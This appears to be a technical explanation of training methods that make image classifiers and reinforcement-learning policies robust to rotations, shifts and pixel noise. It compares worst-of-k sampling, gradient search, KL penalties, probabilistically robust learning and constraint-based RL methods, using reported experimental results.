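On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 10.3 points over random augmentation, but raised accuracy on a single random draw by only 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from fixing failures too rare to affect average accuracy much, as the objective's weights would suggest. The trained network classified 92.4% of random draws correctly, but it still misclassified 30.8% of the images at one or more grid points.

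Only part of the 19.9-point gain on ImageNet is explained by random augmentation having lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by ten points. The grid includes the unperturbed image, so each network can be scored on only the images it classified correctly before any change. Of these, 50% were still classified correctly at every point of the grid after random augmentation, and 69% after worst-of-10 training.

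On MNIST, random augmentation alone raised grid accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%, which left little room for improvement. Worst-of-10 training raised it to 97.3%.

The comparison doesn't hold computing time fixed. Random augmentation with six times as many updates might achieve some of the improvement, although it would still minimise the average loss rather than the loss in the tail.

Engstrom and colleagues also widened the training region to 40° and about 13% of the image size, while testing on the original region. On CIFAR-10, only 42% of the training draws fell inside the test region, but grid accuracy with worst-of-10 training rose from 69.2% to 71.2%. On ImageNet, grid accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.2%. A wider region produces more draws near and beyond the original limits, which helps only if the benefit of training on failures there outweighs the effort spent on perturbations outside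 the test region.

Random draws can also help after training. In a majority vote, the system applies several small random rotations and shifts to each incoming image and outputs the most common label. Together with robust training, voting brought grid accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting on its own did not always help, and it lowered the ordinary MNIST classifier's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

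### More draws, gradient search or a penalty

Engstrom and colleagues expected that a more reliable search for the worst transformation would improve training further. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the search: more draws, and a gradient search of five steps from a random start. They also added a penalty, or regulariser, for changing the output when the image moves. The training objective then becomes

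loss + λ × (distance between the outputs for the original and the transformed image),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two sets of predicted probabilities. In the KL results below, the ordinary loss uses only the original image, and the search looks for the transformation with the largest divergence. The table gives average grid accuracy over five training runs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

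| Perturbation used in training | Penalty | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | None | 58.3% | 82.6% |
| Worst-of-10 | None | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| Gradient search | None | 69.7% | 87.3% |
| One random draw | KL | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | KL | 77.3% | 92.3% |
| Gradient search | KL | 78.9% | 92.6% |

Training on one random draw with the penalty did slightly better than training on the worst of ten draws without it, and needed far fewer forward passes. When compute is limited, it therefore makes sense to try the penalty before raising k. Raising k also helped when combined with the penalty, as going from one draw to ten added almost four points on CIFAR-10.

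Going from 10 to 20 draws added only 0.2 points with the KL penalty and 0.9 points with a penalty on the distance between class scores. According to Yang and colleagues, training took about three times as long. The gain was small partly because doubling k raises the average quantile of the chosen draw only from 90.9% to 95.2%.

Gradient search is a weak way to test these classifiers, but it worked well in training. It beat worst-of-10 on both sets of images with the penalty and did worse without it. On CIFAR-10 the difference without the penalty is small, going by the 70.4% that the paper gives elsewhere for worst-of-10. Reliably finding the worst perturbation is evidently a different task from finding perturbations that are useful for training. Strength as an attack is therefore a poor basis for choosing a training method, and a method that works well in training may not be a sound test.

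Yang and colleagues chose λ using grid accuracy on the test images, which gives the methods with a penalty an unfair advantage. The advantage is probably small, since these methods beat the ones without a penalty over a wide range of λ.

The effect on unperturbed accuracy depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 92.1% to 91.8%, and adding a KL penalty lowered it further, to 90.4%. On SVHN, the two methods raised it from 95.5% to 96.0% and 96.1% respectively. House numbers appear at varying angles in SVHN, so a model that handles rotation better also does better on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, training on the original images alongside the worst-of-10 versions raised unperturbed accuracy to 93.4% but lowered grid accuracy from 71.2% to 68.1%.

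### Noise on every pixel

Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with independent noise on every colour value, so the region had 3,072 dimensions, compared with three for rotations and shifts. They drew new noise each time they passed an image to the network, which corresponds to k = 1, and did not try training on the worst of several draws. They then attacked each image along a single gradient direction, as in their comparison with random draws. The table shows their test results averaged over nine pairs of classes. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the attack length is averaged over the images on which the attack succeeded.

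| Noise in training | Accuracy | Open to attack | Attack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Up to 0.1 per colour value | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Up to 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Up to 1 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

On average, the strongest noise reduced accuracy by nine points and left the share of images open to attack almost unchanged. Noise drawn from balls with matching typical lengths gave similar results. The effect differed greatly between pairs of classes. With the strongest noise, the share open to attack fell from 78% to 62% for ships and trucks but rose from 84% to 97% for horses and ships.

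Sutton and colleagues observe that attacks became longer as the training noise grew. They warn that this may be an illusion, because the less accurate networks misclassify many of the images that would have been easiest to attack, and the test excludes those images. In all nine pairs, successful attacks were shorter with the weakest noise than with no noise. The decision boundary may have moved closer, or training with noise may have made the gradient a better guide to the boundary. Only a stronger search could show which explanation is right.

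Training with noise does little to make the network resist attacks because, in high dimensions, only a small part of the noise lies along any one direction. Noise of up to 0.1 per colour value has a total length of about 3.2, several times that of a typical attack, but it moves the image only about 0.06 along any one direction. The average attack on a network trained without noise needs to move the image 0.91. To move the image even about 0.58 in the harmful direction, the noise must reach 1 per colour value, and it then changes each value by 0.5 on average, which obscures the image.

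Taking the worst of ten draws would help only slightly. For a linear effect, the largest of ten movements in the harmful direction averages about 1.5 times the typical size, so 0.06 would become 0.09. The success of worst-of-10 training on rotations is therefore no reason to expect the same for pixel noise. Sutton and colleagues conclude that removing such weaknesses requires more demanding adversarial training, which deliberately searches for perturbations. They also suggest that reducing the dimension of the data first might bring out the benefits of random noise.

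### Probabilistically robust learning

A developer who cannot find the worst case can also explicitly choose an easier target, as Robey and colleagues do in probabilistically robust learning. For each example, they set aside the worst share ρ of perturbations and aim for a low loss on the rest. They minimise the smallest value t such that the loss exceeds t on at most a share ρ of the region, which is Q(1 − ρ) in the notation above. This value is the essential maximum when ρ = 0 and the median loss when ρ = 50%.

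Unlike worst-of-k, the objective can leave out rare, large losses. For model B, whose bad patch covers 1% of the region, the objective with ρ = 5% is zero whether the loss on the patch is 5 or 1,000. The worst-of-10 objective is 0.48 when the loss is 5 and 96 when it is 1,000.

A quantile is awkward to minimise by gradient steps, so Robey and colleagues' algorithm uses the average loss over the worst share ρ, which is never smaller than the quantile. For model B with a loss of 5 on the patch and ρ = 5%, this average is 1.0. It can be written as

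min over a of { a + E[max(0, loss − a)] / ρ },

and a training program can estimate it from random draws. With ten draws and ρ = 10%, the estimate is exactly the largest of the ten losses. Worst-of-10 training is therefore the ten-draw version of training on the average of the worst tenth, although its objective comes out somewhat lower. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst tenth averages 0.95 and the largest of ten draws averages 0.91.

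Robey and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of candidate models, tolerating a small share of failures reduces the amount of training data needed. For example, suppose there are ten possible images and 252 candidate classifiers, one for each way of choosing five of the images. Each classifier is wrong only on a patch that fills 0.1% of the region around each of its five images.

If a single harmful perturbation counts as a failure, each of the 252 classifiers fails on five images. The best classifier fails on images that rarely occur, and the learner needs data to find out which images are rare. If the learner ignores the worst 1% of perturbations, all the classifiers count as perfect, so it needs no data to choose one. However, an attacker can still use the harmful perturbations.

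### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. Its policy assigns a probability to each action based on the system's observations. A small error in the observations can change the action, so some training methods add a penalty that keeps the policy's output steady. Computing this penalty raises the same problem as before, because the penalty depends on the worst change to the observation within a permitted region.

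*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) brings three such methods into one framework. SA-Reg penalises the largest change that a perturbed observation can cause in the action probabilities. Radial trains against a pessimistic policy, which gives actions with better-than-average results their lowest possible probability and the others their highest. WocaR-RL estimates the return under attack and favours actions that remain good under attack.

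Andam and colleagues describe all three as using convex relaxation instead of sampling perturbations. This is the kind of calculation that CROWN performs for the example network, and it encloses every output that the policy could give within the region. Whereas worst-of-k training can overlook real failures, training on a relaxation can overestimate the worst case and put effort into preventing changes that no permitted perturbation produces.

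Relaxation is practical here partly because the policies in the experiments are small, with two layers of 64 units. Even at this scale, sampling would be a weak way to estimate the worst case. HalfCheetah, a simulated robot in the tests, has 17 observed values, and each can change by up to a fixed amount. If all 17 affected the output linearly and equally, the worst of ten uniform draws would typically have only about a fifth of the largest possible effect.

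A sample maximum does appear in the new methods that Andam and colleagues propose, called RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". Their starting point is a bound on the return that an attacker can take away:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ (2R / (1 − γ)²) · E[D].

Here J(π) is the normal return and J(π_wc) is the return under the worst attack. R is the largest absolute reward, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. D is the largest change a permitted perturbation can cause in the action probabilities, and E[D] is its average over the states the policy visits.

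The methods estimate R as the largest absolute reward in the runs collected with the current policy, because nobody can check every state. This estimate can be too small. If the true R is twice the observed one, the calculated bound is half what it should be. The coverage guarantee does not apply to this estimate, because successive states in a run are not independent draws. An attacked system may also reach states that a normal run never visits, and the largest rewards or penalties may occur there.

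Andam and colleagues also simplify the constraint in other ways, such as leaving out terms for the change from one version of the policy to the next, so the evidence for the RaC methods is mainly experimental. They tested each method against 2,328 trained attackers on each of three simulated robots. The table compares SA-Reg with RaC-SA, the version built on the bound above, by the lowest return across three families of attack.

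| Simulated robot | SA-Reg | RaC-SA |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 3,866 |

RaC-SA did much better than SA-Reg on two robots and slightly worse on the third. But the two methods differ in several ways, including a penalty weight in RaC-SA that adjusts itself during training, so we can't tell from the results how much harm the low estimate of R does. Andam and colleagues also reported the policy that performed best under attack among several candidates, which tends to make every method look better than it is. Even 2,328 attackers give only an upper limit on the worst-case return.
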